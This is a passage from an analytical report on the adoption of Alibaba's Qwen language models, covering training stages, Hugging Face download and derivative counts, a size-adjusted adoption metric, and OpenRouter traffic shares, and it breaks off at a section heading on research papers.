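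The team trained all the models on this text in three stages. The first used more than 30 trillion tokens of general material in 119 languages and dialects, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. The second used about 5 trillion tokens with more science, mathematics and programming. The third used hundreds of billions of tokens in sequences of up to 32,768, so that the models could handle long documents.

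Turning the largest of the resulting base models into assistants took four more stages:

1. The team fine-tuned the model on problems with long written-out solutions, to start it reasoning step by step.
2. It then gave the model 3,995 hard problems with checkable answers and rewarded correct solutions. Over 170 training steps, the flagship's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 70.1 to 85.1.
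3. It mixed examples with and without written-out reasoning. After this stage, a user could turn the reasoning, or "thinking", on or off with a short command in the message.
4. It rewarded good performance on more than 20 other kinds of task, such as following instructions and using tools.

The third stage also let users stop the model partway through its reasoning, insert a sentence telling it to answer now, and get an answer based on what it had worked out so far. The team had not trained this ability directly. Users could set a limit on the model's thinking, and the answers generally improved as the limit rose.

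Alibaba gave up the combined design within months, releasing the July 2025 updates as separate "Instruct" and "Thinking" models. Downloads suggest that most people want direct answers. On 24 November 2026, Qwen's *Collections* page on Hugging Face showed monthly downloads for three pairs of large models. In each pair, the Instruct version had three to four times as many downloads as the Thinking version, including the compressed copies shown there. Later models, including Qwen3.8-27B, combine the two modes again.

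The team trained the small Qwen3 models through distillation instead of the four stages. In distillation, a small "student" model is trained to imitate a large "teacher". The teacher, either Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter flagship, first wrote answers for the student to copy. Then the student wrote its own answers, and the training software compared the two models' probabilities for each possible next token.

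Suppose the student model has written "the sum is" and gives the correct number a 40% chance of coming next, while the teacher model gives it 90%. Distillation moves the student's whole set of probabilities towards the teacher's. The student gets a correction at every token, which provides more information than a reward for a correct final answer. The Qwen team found that distillation gave better results than reward-based training and used less computing power, so once the large models existed, the team could offer a full range of small ones with little extra computing.

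In the Qwen team's own tests, the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models roughly twice their size. Someone running the 7B Qwen2.5 model could get similar results from the 4B Qwen3 model, which at 16 bits needs 8 gigabytes of memory instead of 14.

### Small models have most of the downloads

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. The 7–9B class alone has 33.8%, and the 1–5B class has nearly as much. Small models have an even larger share in Hugging Face's own figures. Models under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of downloads of models whose size is known, and models over 100 billion account for 1%, as 华尔街见闻 reported from the summer survey. That count includes embedding models and classifiers, which are usually tiny.

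Qwen's lead comes from its smaller models. Six Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 8B, had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, counting their quantised versions, while OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu AI had 32.8 million combined. The six models made up only about a fifth of Qwen's 153.6 million downloads that month. The rest came from Qwen2.5, the vision models and other parts of the family.

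The next table is based on the May 2026 lists. Its last column gives Alibaba's share of downloads among the ten models in each class.

| Size class | Most downloaded model | Most downloaded Qwen model | Qwen's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | Qwen3-0.6B (108.0 million) | Qwen3-0.6B (108.0 million) | 62% |
| 1–5B | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct (206.8 million) | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct (206.8 million) | 81% |
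| 7–9B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (152.4 million) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (133.8 million) | 45% |
| 10–50B | gpt-oss-20b (68.3 million) | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (37.6 million) | 40% |
| 50–100B | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (21.6 million) | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct (15.3 million) | 32% |
| 100–250B | gpt-oss-120b (37.8 million) | Qwen3-235B-A22B (4.4 million) | 20% |
| Over 250B | DeepSeek-R1 (24.8 million) | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (3.8 million) | 3% |

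Qwen has the top model only in the two smallest size classes. In the 7–9B class, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 have each gained just under 7 million downloads a month since release. *Qwen3.5 family*, Winkler's article for the German technology site heise, described Hugging Face's model page as close to a "monoculture". That description fits the 1–5B class, where seven of the ten models are Qwen and the other three are Llama, but not the larger classes.

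Lambert and Brand write that Qwen has a significant lead in every size class except the largest, where DeepSeek has 47% of the downloads. But their top-ten lists suggest that Qwen loses its lead at smaller sizes than that. Between 50 and 100 billion parameters, the listed Llama models have 47.9 million downloads to Qwen's 28.1 million. In the next class up, gpt-oss-120b alone has more than twice as many downloads as the four listed Qwen models. Qwen models outside the top ten would narrow these gaps, but it would take many of them to close the gaps.

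Other Chinese developers get much more of their downloads from large models. In the first seven months of 2026, models of more than 70 billion parameters accounted for 88% of Moonshot's downloads, 55% of DeepSeek's and nearly all of MiniMax's, according to 华尔街见闻. The share was close to zero for Google and Microsoft.

The models Alibaba displays most prominently have few downloads compared with the family as a whole. The November *Collections* page showed 27 models, mostly large or specialised. Together they had about 8.7 million downloads in the preceding month, or 3% of Qwen's monthly average earlier in the year. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, the leading Qwen model in its class in May, had fallen to 129,000 downloads a month.

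### The strange case of Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct

Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct is the most downloaded model on any of the May lists, though few people discuss it. It is the smallest model in the vision line that *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Cai et al., 2025) describes. Alibaba opened the model's repository in October 2025, and seven months later it had 206.8 million downloads, an average of almost a million a day.

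The Hub's download count for Qwen3-VL-2B seems too high to reflect how many people wanted the model. Qwen's page for it had only 12 discussion threads by late August 2026, whereas Qwen4-35B-A3B had 46 within days of its release. LM Studio's *Qwen3 VL 2B* listed 938,900 downloads by September, while the Hub had counted more than 200 times as many by May.

Downloads of the other Qwen3-VL sizes are better evidence of why this model is so far ahead. Neither the 4B nor the 8B version made the top ten in its class, so they had fewer than 39.4 million and 30.2 million downloads, respectively. Downloads were split much more evenly in the previous vision generation, where the 3B and 7B models had 80.0 million and 64.6 million. If people were choosing Qwen3-VL for its quality, some would have picked the slightly larger and better versions, making the split more even. Such a large lead for a single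 model suggests that one or a few automated systems had its name written into their code.

This could have happened in many places. The model is small and has a new design, so it is a natural choice for software tests. Some programs also include it as a ready-made option. Voxel51's *qwen3-vl-2b-instruct-torch*, for example, documents a tool that uses the model to find objects in pictures. Most of the requests probably transferred very little data. Qwen's file list gives the model's size as 4.27 gigabytes, so 206.8 million full copies would total about 880 million gigabytes. Checks of a small settings file also count as downloads, and they more likely explain much of the total.

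Some of the use is real. In one thread, a user described running a heavily quantised copy on security camera footage. Nobody seems to have traced where most of the requests came from.

Qwen would still lead Llama without this model. Even if all 206.8 million of its downloads had happened by the end of February, the rest of the family would have had 735 million, against Llama's 476 million. Qwen's lead in December 2025 is less certain without it. The model averaged about 29 million downloads a month. If it had that many in December, the rest of the family had 58.5 million, slightly fewer than the eight rivals' 61.3 million. The model was only two months old, so its December figure was probably lower, but the January headlines may still have depended a good deal on this one small model.

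### Allowing for size

A plain ranking by downloads mostly shows who makes small models. Lambert and Brand therefore devised the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, which compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

$$\mathrm{RAM}(m,t)=\frac{D(m,t)}{C_{10}(b,t)}$$

Here *D* is the number of downloads model *m* had *t* days after release, and *C*₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count among models in the same size class *b* at that age. The score uses tenth place because a few huge successes like Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct would badly distort an average. A score above 1 means the model had more downloads than the tenth-ranked model in its class at the same age.

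Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-highest count for a 1–5B model at that age was 500,000, so Qwen3.5-4B's score was 2.4 million divided by 500,000, or 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had slightly more downloads after 30 days, 2.7 million, but its score was 13.1 because models of that size normally get far fewer downloads than 1–5B models.

| Model | Size class | Downloads after 30 days | RAM |
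|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1–5B | 2.4 million | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek OCR | 1–5B | 4.3 million | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 10–50B | 5.0 million | 8.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 (Nvidia) | 10–50B | 1.1 million | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 100–250B | 1.5 million | 7.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100–250B | 2.7 million | 13.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | 100–250B | 3.1 million | 14.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Over 250B | 2.2 million | 10.1 |
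| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | Over 250B | 4.4 million | 20.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Over 250B | 1.4 million | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Over 250B | 114,000 | 0.5 |

All four Qwen3.5 models scored several times higher than the tenth-place model in their size class, so Qwen's popularity isn't only due to small models. But in three of the four classes another developer's model scored higher, usually about twice as high. After allowing for size, Alibaba's advantage is that it does well in every class, while Nvidia, for instance, had one exceptional launch and one fairly ordinary one.

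In the 1–5B class, the metric understates how a new Qwen model did against other companies' models, because most of the leading models it is compared with are also Qwen models. In the larger classes, the metric overstates Qwen's performance. Lambert and Brand add up downloads of all the official formats of the model they are scoring, but count compressed copies as separate models in the lists they compare it with. They credit Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with 6.4 million downloads after 90 days, for a score of 5.85. Its main repository alone had only 3.8 million at about that age, which would have given a score of about 3.5.

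Scores above 1 have also become easier to get, because downloads on the Hub have grown so fast that a new model starts with a much larger audience than older models in its class did. Comparing recent models with each other is therefore safer than comparing them with the threshold of 1.

The metric also does not remove automated downloads. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads 90 days after release and scored 0.6. It was on the May list with 16 million before it was 180 days old. Few organisations can run a 685-billion-parameter model, so a jump of 15 million in less than three months looks much more like repeated requests than new users, unless one of the two figures is wrong.

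### Why Qwen is downloaded so much

Hugging Face attributes Qwen's influence to its range of sizes and tasks, its frequent updates, and developers' habit of reusing the models as components. The range of sizes is the easiest of these explanations to support with evidence. Alibaba has models in all seven size classes of the May lists, and its share of downloads is largest in the classes with the most downloads. Llama has no models between 13 and 70 billion parameters on the lists, and DeepSeek's own designs, apart from its specialised OCR model, are mostly very large.

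But small size and a permissive licence can't be the only reasons people download Qwen. Microsoft's Phi models are also small and have the MIT licence, but none of them is on the lists. Google released Gemma 3 a month before Qwen3, in sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and only two of its models are on the lists.

Licences can explain little of the difference. According to 华尔街见闻, 81% of the 178 Chinese models over 20 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 had an Apache or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American models of that size. Permissive licences could help Chinese models as a group, but they don't distinguish Qwen from DeepSeek or Z.ai. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also leads its class despite Meta's custom licence.

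Qwen2.5 allows a more direct test of whether licensing affects downloads, because Alibaba released the 3B model for non-commercial use only and the next smaller and larger sizes under Apache 2.0. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has 89.4 million downloads, compared with 175.0 million for the 1.5B and 133.8 million for the 7B. This suggests that the restriction reduces downloads, but among the vision models, the 3B has the same restriction and still has more downloads than the freely licensed 7B. The licence may put off some companies, but it has not kept people from downloading tens of millions of copies, and automated tests would ignore it anyway.

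Frequent releases seem to matter because the old models stay in use. Qwen2.5 has more downloads than Qwen3 on the May lists, so each release adds to the models that software keeps downloading rather than simply replacing the previous generation. Large models are an exception. In November 2026, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had 837,000 monthly downloads, ten times as many as the smaller 235B Instruct model of July 2025. People who can afford to run a model that size probably want the best available and switch quickly.

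Quality is a plausible reason for choosing Qwen over Gemma or Phi. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the base version of Qwen3-32B scored 65.5, compared with 52.9 for Gemma 3 27B and 56.1 for Llama 4 Scout, which has over three times as many parameters as the Qwen model. The Qwen team ran these tests itself, but used the same procedure for every model. There is less evidence for newer models. eWeek noted that Alibaba's release materials for Qwen3.8-27B did not include a full like-for-like comparison with competing models.

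Both quality and automated testing can raise a small model's download count. A developer who likes Qwen3-0.6B builds it into a product, and the product's tests then download it thousands of times. The count doesn't show how many of the 108 million downloads were repeats of this kind. Removing repeats may change the ranking of developers, since *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which excludes them, puts DeepSeek ahead of Qwen.

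Download counts reflect people's preferences better for large models than for small ones, since hardly anyone downloads 807 gigabytes to test a program, although small requests can inflate even the large models' counts. Among large models, Qwen has a solid following, but GLM-5, GPT-OSS 120B and Nemotron 3 Super all had stronger launches. The counts by model therefore support the view that Qwen's lead comes from many small models that people keep using. Finding out whether people also like those small models best would require an estimate of how many different users each one has, which would have to come from Hugging Face's request logs.

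## Fine-tunes and other models built on Qwen

By November 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 170,000 models made from Qwen, according to 凤凰网, which took the figure from Hugging Face's autumn report. A derivative is better evidence than a download that somebody chose Qwen on purpose, because publishing one takes more effort. An automated test may download Qwen3-0.6B thousands of times a month, but it doesn't normally train and upload a new model. However, derivatives range from models trained for weeks to automatic file conversions.

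### How the Hub records a model's parent

The person who uploads a model states what they made it from. Each repository can have a model card, a text file that begins with structured information, including a base_model line that names the parent. Someone who fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B would enter "Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B" there. The Hub displays the parent on the new model's page and lets visitors search for other models made from it. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the Hub also works out whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantised copy or a merge, and the uploader can correct the result. Many training programs fill in the card's information automatically when they upload a model.

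A fine-tune in the narrow sense is a complete model whose weights have changed through further training. *Supervised Fine Tuning of Large Language Models for Domain Specific Knowledge Graph* (2025), for example, describes training four models to extract information about historical figures from Hunan, China. Three of the four were based on Qwen, one of them through a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen.

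An adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of new ones. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the training software represents the change to a large table of weights *W* as the product of two narrow tables, *B* and *A*:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, they contain 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% as many. This makes adapters inexpensive to train and quick to upload. Running an adapter also requires a copy of the original model, so adapters for Qwen probably add to Qwen's downloads.

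Merges and quantised copies need no training. The simplest way to merge two models of the same design is to average their weights.

All four types start from another model's weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts only such models as derivatives, so it excludes a model that copies Qwen's design or code but is trained from scratch.

### Mostly adapters

Seven in ten Qwen derivatives are adapters, according to *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset on Hugging Face that sorts derivatives by type. The dataset has no clear date, but its total for Qwen is consistent with spring 2026. The Meta row in this table combines the "meta" and "facebook" accounts, which the dataset lists separately.

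| Developer | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Quantised copies | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 | 1,761 | 134,553 |
| Google | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 | 218 | 74,703 |
| Meta | 14,849 | 33,112 | 4,028 | 945 | 52,934 |
| Black Forest Labs | 37,779 | 812 | 211 | 21 | 38,823 |

Without the adapters, Qwen's lead nearly disappears. Qwen has 40,233 other derivatives, compared with 38,085 for Meta and 35,838 for Google. Google and Meta both have more full fine-tunes than Qwen.

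The use of adapters doesn't disprove Qwen's lead. Many of Google's and Meta's most popular models predate LoRA, which was introduced in 2021, so people had to fine-tune them in full. For a language model with billions of parameters, an adapter is often the sensible choice. But adapters are easy to produce in bulk. Someone who tries fifty training settings can upload fifty adapters, and each one counts as a derivative. The 17 base models from Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image generators, have almost 38,000 adapters. Alibaba also makes image generators, and the dataset doesn't show how many of Qwen's adapters are for those.

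The dataset also lists no merges for any of its twenty developers, although merges exist and Hugging Face's instructions include an example. The program that compiled the dataset may have skipped models with more than one parent.

### Alibaba's totals and Hugging Face's

The totals that Alibaba gave for Qwen derivatives in January and August 2026 were both far above Hugging Face's.

| Date | Total | Source | What it covers |
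|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Over 180,000 | Alibaba, in China Daily | Not specified |
| March 2026 | Over 113,000 | Hugging Face | Qwen derivatives |
| March 2026 | Over 200,000 | Hugging Face | All models that tag Qwen |
| August 2026 | 151,448 | Hugging Face, in Constellation Research | Qwen derivatives |
| August 2026 | Over 300,000 | Alibaba, in Fortune | Not specified |
| November 2026 | Over 170,000 | Hugging Face, in 凤凰网 | Qwen derivatives |

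In November, Hugging Face's total was still below the one Alibaba had given in January. TNW noted the difference between the two August figures but did not explain it, and Alibaba has not published its method.

The gap between Alibaba's count and Hugging Face's also grew. According to Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, people added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. That is a total of 38,000 to 45,000, so Hugging Face's count must have been about 107,000 to 113,000 at the start of the year. Over much the same period, Alibaba's total rose by 120,000, or about 560 a day. Either Alibaba changed its method between January and August, or it was counting a kind of derivative that Hugging Face leaves out and whose number was growing much faster.

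Published figures support only one possible explanation for the different totals, which is that some counts include every model tagged Qwen. In March, Hugging Face wrote that its count of more than 113,000 would rise to over 200,000 if it included these models. Uploaders can add any tag, and the Hub adds some automatically, so a model could have a Qwen tag without naming a Qwen parent in its base_model line. Alibaba's January figure lies between the two March figures, and a tag count would explain it quite well, but nobody has shown that Alibaba counted this way. For a tag count to explain the August figure too, the number of tagged models would have to have grown by half in five months.

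Derivatives of derivatives are another likely reason. When someone fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model, the base_model line lists Unsloth, so a count of Alibaba's direct descendants leaves out the new model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found large lines of descent that varied widely in size and shape. A public tool, *Hugging Face Model Derivatives Explorer*, follows such lines for up to ten steps, so counting indirect derivatives is technically possible, but there is no evidence that Alibaba used the tool.

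Hugging Face's August report puts a rough upper limit on Unsloth's contribution. Unsloth was the third-largest source of derivatives, behind Alibaba and Google, and Google had 82,506. Even if Unsloth had nearly that many and all of them traced back to Qwen, the total would be about 234,000. Counting indirect descendants could close the gap only if tens of thousands more came through other accounts.

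Some models have no usable base_model line. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found models that name their parent only in the model card and others that name it only in the configuration file. A program that reads only the cards would miss the second group. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) had to combine several fields to reconstruct which models were built on which others.

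It is unclear how many derivatives are missed this way. On librarian-bots' *Base model explorer*, 37.6% of about 889,000 models had information about a base model, but the rest include models trained from scratch, which have no base model. The Hub now has more than three times as many models, so the percentage may have changed. Untagged models would raise Alibaba's total above Hugging Face's only if Alibaba had some other way to find them.

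Alibaba may also have included derivatives on ModelScope. As Fortune reported it, the company's August statement referred to Qwen's "ecosystem" and named no website. But ModelScope had only a little over 170,000 models in April 2026. For ModelScope alone to account for the missing 149,000, nearly nine in ten of all its models would have to be Qwen derivatives that Hugging Face hadn't counted. Even if ModelScope grew quickly over the summer, it is very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

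Counting indirect descendants, loosely tagged models and models on ModelScope could plausibly bring the total to 300,000. Until Alibaba explains its method, the Hugging Face figures are better to use because they come from the site that hosts the models. They are also enough to put Qwen first. The August count was 2.6 times Meta's, or about 58,000, and 4.7 times the count for Llama alone.

### Qwen's share of new derivatives

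Lambert and Brand use a stricter count, in which Qwen's lead looks larger. They start from the base_model line but keep a derivative only if its parent is on their list of tracked models and it has more than five downloads. They also exclude copies in GGUF and MLX, a similar format, because people repeatedly convert popular small models into them.

On this count, 1% of new derivatives were built on Qwen in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Chinese developers together had 70% that month, so those other than Alibaba, including DeepSeek, had one or two percentage points at most. Qwen's share of downloads of Chinese models was also high, but much lower than its share of derivatives of Chinese models.

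The 69% may overstate Qwen's usual share. Lambert and Brand describe May 2025 to March 2026 as a fairly stable period in which Qwen had 40% or more and was growing slowly. A rise to 69% isn't slow, and the release of Qwen3.5 in February 2026 may have set off a burst of new fine-tunes. A figure between 40% and 69% is probably a better guide to an ordinary month in that period.

The percentage also depends on the list of parent models, which includes only models that write text. In *hf derivatives monthly*, which also covers image generators and classifiers, Qwen has 38% of the derivatives of the eight largest accounts, so its share of all derivatives must be lower. The 38% figure also includes models from earlier years, when people rarely built on Qwen. Lambert and Brand's percentage is more useful for finding out which language models developers now build on.

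The five-download threshold removes models that nobody ever loaded. But a handful of automated requests would be enough to meet it, so the models that remain may still have no regular users.

### When Qwen took the lead

Sources disagree about when Qwen became the most popular base for derivative models. Lambert and Brand write that Qwen became the primary choice "as early as June 2024". But they also say that the unusual figure for that month is "mostly due to spam" that got through their filter, and that Meta's lead in derivatives was largest in the second half of 2024. Hugging Face dates Qwen's lead to mid-2025.

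June 2024 is the less convincing date. The lead then was mostly spam and disappeared by August, so it is weak evidence of what developers preferred, though some of the jump may have been real interest in Qwen2, which Alibaba released in June.

The other evidence is reasonably consistent. Qwen's rise began with Qwen2.5 in September 2024, while Meta was still ahead. By May 2025 Qwen had at least 40% of new derivatives each month, and nobody else was close. It must have taken a lasting monthly lead between those dates, most likely in early 2025. Hugging Face's date seems to refer to the total number of derivatives. Qwen would have taken that lead later than the monthly one, because Llama had thousands of derivatives from earlier years.

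On either measure, developers were building on Qwen more than on Llama before Qwen passed Llama in downloads at the end of August 2025. Derivatives may have been an early sign of the change, since people who fine-tune models tend to try new releases quickly, while ordinary software keeps downloading the model its programmers first chose. One case isn't enough to show that derivatives generally predict downloads.

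### Three models made from Qwen

DeepSeek's R1 distillations are probably the best-known models built on Qwen. R1 has 671 billion parameters, too many for most people to run, and in January 2025 DeepSeek had no small general-purpose model of comparable ability. It therefore fine-tuned existing models on R1's answers, including the step-by-step reasoning before each one. This was simpler than the distillation Alibaba later used for Qwen3, because the smaller models only learned to imitate text.

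DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B started with Qwen's design, vocabulary and weights, including what Qwen had already learned, and was then trained to work through problems the way R1 does. By May 2026 it had 24.7 million downloads, according to Lambert and Brand, compared with 24.8 million for R1 itself and 22.2 million for Alibaba's own Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The Hub counts the distilled model's downloads under DeepSeek, even though all of its weights started out as Alibaba's.

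DeepSeek did the same with Llama, and the 70B version had 4.6 million downloads. It is more than twice as large as the 32B Qwen version, so the difference in downloads doesn't show that people preferred Qwen as a base.

*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* links Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B to two parent models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Google's SigLIP 2, which turns images into lists of numbers. Eagle got its ability to write and follow instructions from Qwen and its ability to process images from SigLIP 2. Judging by the model names, most of its roughly eight billion parameters started as Qwen's. Nvidia found it worthwhile to start from Qwen here even though it has plenty of computing power and its own competing Nemotron models.

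The study records Eagle as a merge, which shows how loose the label is. Hugging Face tells people who merge models to list two or more parents, and the Hub can infer the relationship from the model card. A vision model joined to a language model may therefore get the same label as a model made by averaging the weights of two chatbots.

Unsloth compressed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to four bits per parameter without any further training. The compressed copy needs only about a quarter of the original's memory. DeepSeek built the original from an Alibaba model, so a count of direct derivatives would credit Unsloth's copy to DeepSeek rather than Alibaba.

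### How far developers depend on Qwen

Developers have switched base models quickly when starting new projects. By Lambert and Brand's count, 57% of new derivatives in December 2023 were built on Mistral models. By February 2026, all European model makers combined had a 4% share. Meta lost three quarters of its peak share in eighteen months. Qwen's share could fall as fast if another company released a better range of small models, because someone starting a new fine-tune has little reason to stay with Qwen.

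Existing derivatives are harder to move to another base model. An adapter works only with the model it was trained on, because it consists of corrections to that model's weights. To switch, its maker needs the original training data and has to train and test again. But Alibaba can't recall the weights, so the makers of these derivatives don't depend on its continued goodwill the way its cloud customers do. They can't easily get rid of anything undesirable that Qwen learned from its undisclosed training data.

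Developers depend on Alibaba for newer models to build on. The company has already kept its latest flagship closed, and TNW reported in August that the Chinese government was weighing limits on foreign access to the country's best models. If the releases stopped, Qwen would probably decline slowly, as Llama has, and developers would have time to find a replacement. Meta published few models in the year to March 2026, yet Llama still accounted for about 10% of new derivatives.

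Derivative counts are also a poor guide to how much people rely on the derivative models. A tiny fraction of the Hub's repositories receive nearly all the downloads, so the great majority of Qwen's derivatives may get very little use. The published totals also don't show how many people made them. Two hundred new repositories a day could come from two hundred developers or from a few dozen who upload every experiment.

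Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were derived from Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻. These derivatives include fine-tunes, quantised copies, format conversions and versions adapted to particular chips. The chipmaker AMD uploaded many such conversions but no original base model of that size. The article doesn't break down the parent models by company. Qwen has only a small share of downloads in the largest size class, so DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai may well matter more there. Qwen is strongest as a parent among models that one person can fine-tune on a single machine.

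## Evidence of actual use: hosted traffic, research papers and companies

Download and derivative counts both come from Hugging Face, so an error in how it counts could distort both. Requests to hosted models, scientific papers and companies' own statements can be used to check them independently. Qwen is ahead of Llama in hosted traffic and papers as well as downloads. But DeepSeek gets several times as much hosted traffic as Qwen, although it had only about a fifth of Qwen's downloads at the start of 2026.

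### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. A developer's program sends OpenRouter a prompt and the name of a model. OpenRouter forwards the prompt to a company that runs that model, then sends back the answer. It logs the number of tokens in each prompt and answer. A model's token share is its percentage of all tokens logged.

Measuring hosted traffic avoids the worst problems of download counts, because a program that only checks a settings file adds nothing to the total, and a heavily used chatbot adds more than a little-used one.

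In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% of open-model tokens and Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, had 27.2%, according to Lambert and Brand. They don't state Qwen's share, but they give Chinese developers a combined 72.7%, which leaves 14.4% for Qwen, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and all other Chinese developers. Qwen's own share was probably much smaller. An undated snapshot of OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*, apparently from about the same time, has no Qwen model among the week's ten most used models, open or closed. Z.ai's GLM 4.7 was tenth with 170 billion tokens, about two fifths as many as Xiaomi's model.

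Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures only for each month's ten most used open models, so zero means that no Llama model was in the top ten. Some people were surely still using Llama. The same cut-off also understates Qwen's share, because its users are spread over so many models.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by combining the figures for each developer's open models. Between November 2024 and November 2025, OpenRouter processed 14.37 trillion tokens with DeepSeek's models, 5.59 trillion with Qwen's and 3.96 trillion with Meta's. Qwen ranked second, with about 17% of the tokens of the ten largest open-model developers. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so they have an interest in presenting OpenRouter as a good sample of the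 market, but no obvious reason to favor one Chinese developer over another.

### Qwen's share during 2026

Qwen's share of OpenRouter traffic was briefly much higher in spring 2026. In the four weeks to mid-April it had 12.7% of all tokens, including those from closed models, compared with 2.2% a year earlier. Xiaomi had 13.0% and DeepSeek 6.3%. These figures come from Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), a small independent analysis of OpenRouter's published data.

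Most of the surge came from one new model, and much of it was free. In the week from 30 March to 5 April, the free version of Qwen3.6 Plus processed 4.6 trillion tokens, more than any other model, although Alibaba had launched it only that Thursday. A preview version came third with 1.64 trillion, according to The Manila Times' *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026). Together, the two versions account for almost two thirds of the 9.71 trillion tokens that Codesota counted for all Qwen models over four weeks. OpenRouter credits traffic to a developer whether or not the model's weights are public, so such a surge does not necessarily reflect use of open-weight models.

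It did not last, and no Qwen model was among the ten most used in the week to 15 September, according to OpenRouter. In a copy of the rankings from November, Qwen was sixth among model developers, with 5.7% of text requests in the week beginning 2 November, while DeepSeek had 31.8%. OpenRouter switched from counting tokens to counting requests for this comparison. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose most used models are closed, together had 38.7%. Qwen had about 9% of the remaining requests.

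| Period | Qwen's share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to November 2025 | 17% | Tokens of the ten largest open-model developers | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| January 2026 | At most 14.4% | Tokens of the ten most used open models | Lambert and Brand |
| Mid-March to mid-April 2026 | 12.7% | All tokens, open and closed | Codesota |
| Week of 2 November 2026 | 5.7% | All text requests, open and closed | OpenRouter |

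The rows have different denominators, so the table doesn't show a steady decline. The April figure is the best of the four because its denominator includes closed models, which had most of the traffic in 2025.

DeepSeek still led at the end of November. By 22 November, two of its models had ranked first and second on OpenRouter for five weeks in a row, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

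### Why a download leader can trail in traffic

The simplest reason is that people who download a small model don't need OpenRouter, while nearly everyone who wants to use DeepSeek's V3 or R1 has to use a hosted service. According to Lambert and Brand, these two models accounted for up to 75.6% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in June 2025.

Token counts also give most weight to the people who send the most text. Suppose a shop runs a small Qwen model on its own server to sort 10,000 customer messages a day, each 200 tokens long. That is 2 million tokens a day, and OpenRouter counts none of them. Now suppose a programmer uses a coding agent that sends 100,000 tokens of code with each of 100 requests a day. That is 10 million tokens a day from one person. Agents do dominate OpenRouter. The three apps with the most traffic on its November page were Hermes Agent, Claude Code and Kilo Code,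 all agents that carry out long tasks. OpenRouter traffic is therefore mainly evidence of which models people choose for long agent tasks.

Price matters a great deal to anyone who sends that much text. Xiaomi's model, or at least the version on the January list, was free when it took its 27.2%, and so was the Qwen model that led in April. Four of the ten most used models in early November had "Flash" in their names, which developers use for their fast, cheap versions. Quality seems to matter less than one might expect. In one week in September, a version of Qwen3.8 Max tied for first on the intelligence index that OpenRouter displays, but no Qwen model made the top ten by tokens.

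A low price also means that a developer's share of tokens overstates its share of income. Codesota multiplied each developer's tokens by current list prices and estimated that Qwen received 4.6% of spending on OpenRouter in the spring, about a third of its token share. Anthropic had slightly fewer tokens but received an estimated 46.3%. The Open Source Initiative, citing Mozilla, reports that open models in general had 20% of tokens but 4% of revenue.

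OpenRouter counts only the requests that pass through it. Chinese companies that use Qwen through Alibaba's cloud have no reason to add an American intermediary, so the data probably underrepresent Qwen's home market. This may lower Qwen's share relative to those of American developers without explaining why DeepSeek's is so much larger, since DeepSeek has the same home market and also runs its own service.

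Shares on OpenRouter also change much faster than downloads, because a developer can switch models by changing one name in a program, while much of a download count comes from software set up long ago. Token shares therefore mostly reflect what developers want this month. Llama lost its entire top-ten share within seven months of its peak, while it was still getting about 25 million downloads a month on the Hub. Mozilla found that Google had led OpenRouter in requests for 51 weeks before DeepSeek passed it on 3 August 2026.

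### How often scientists use Qwen

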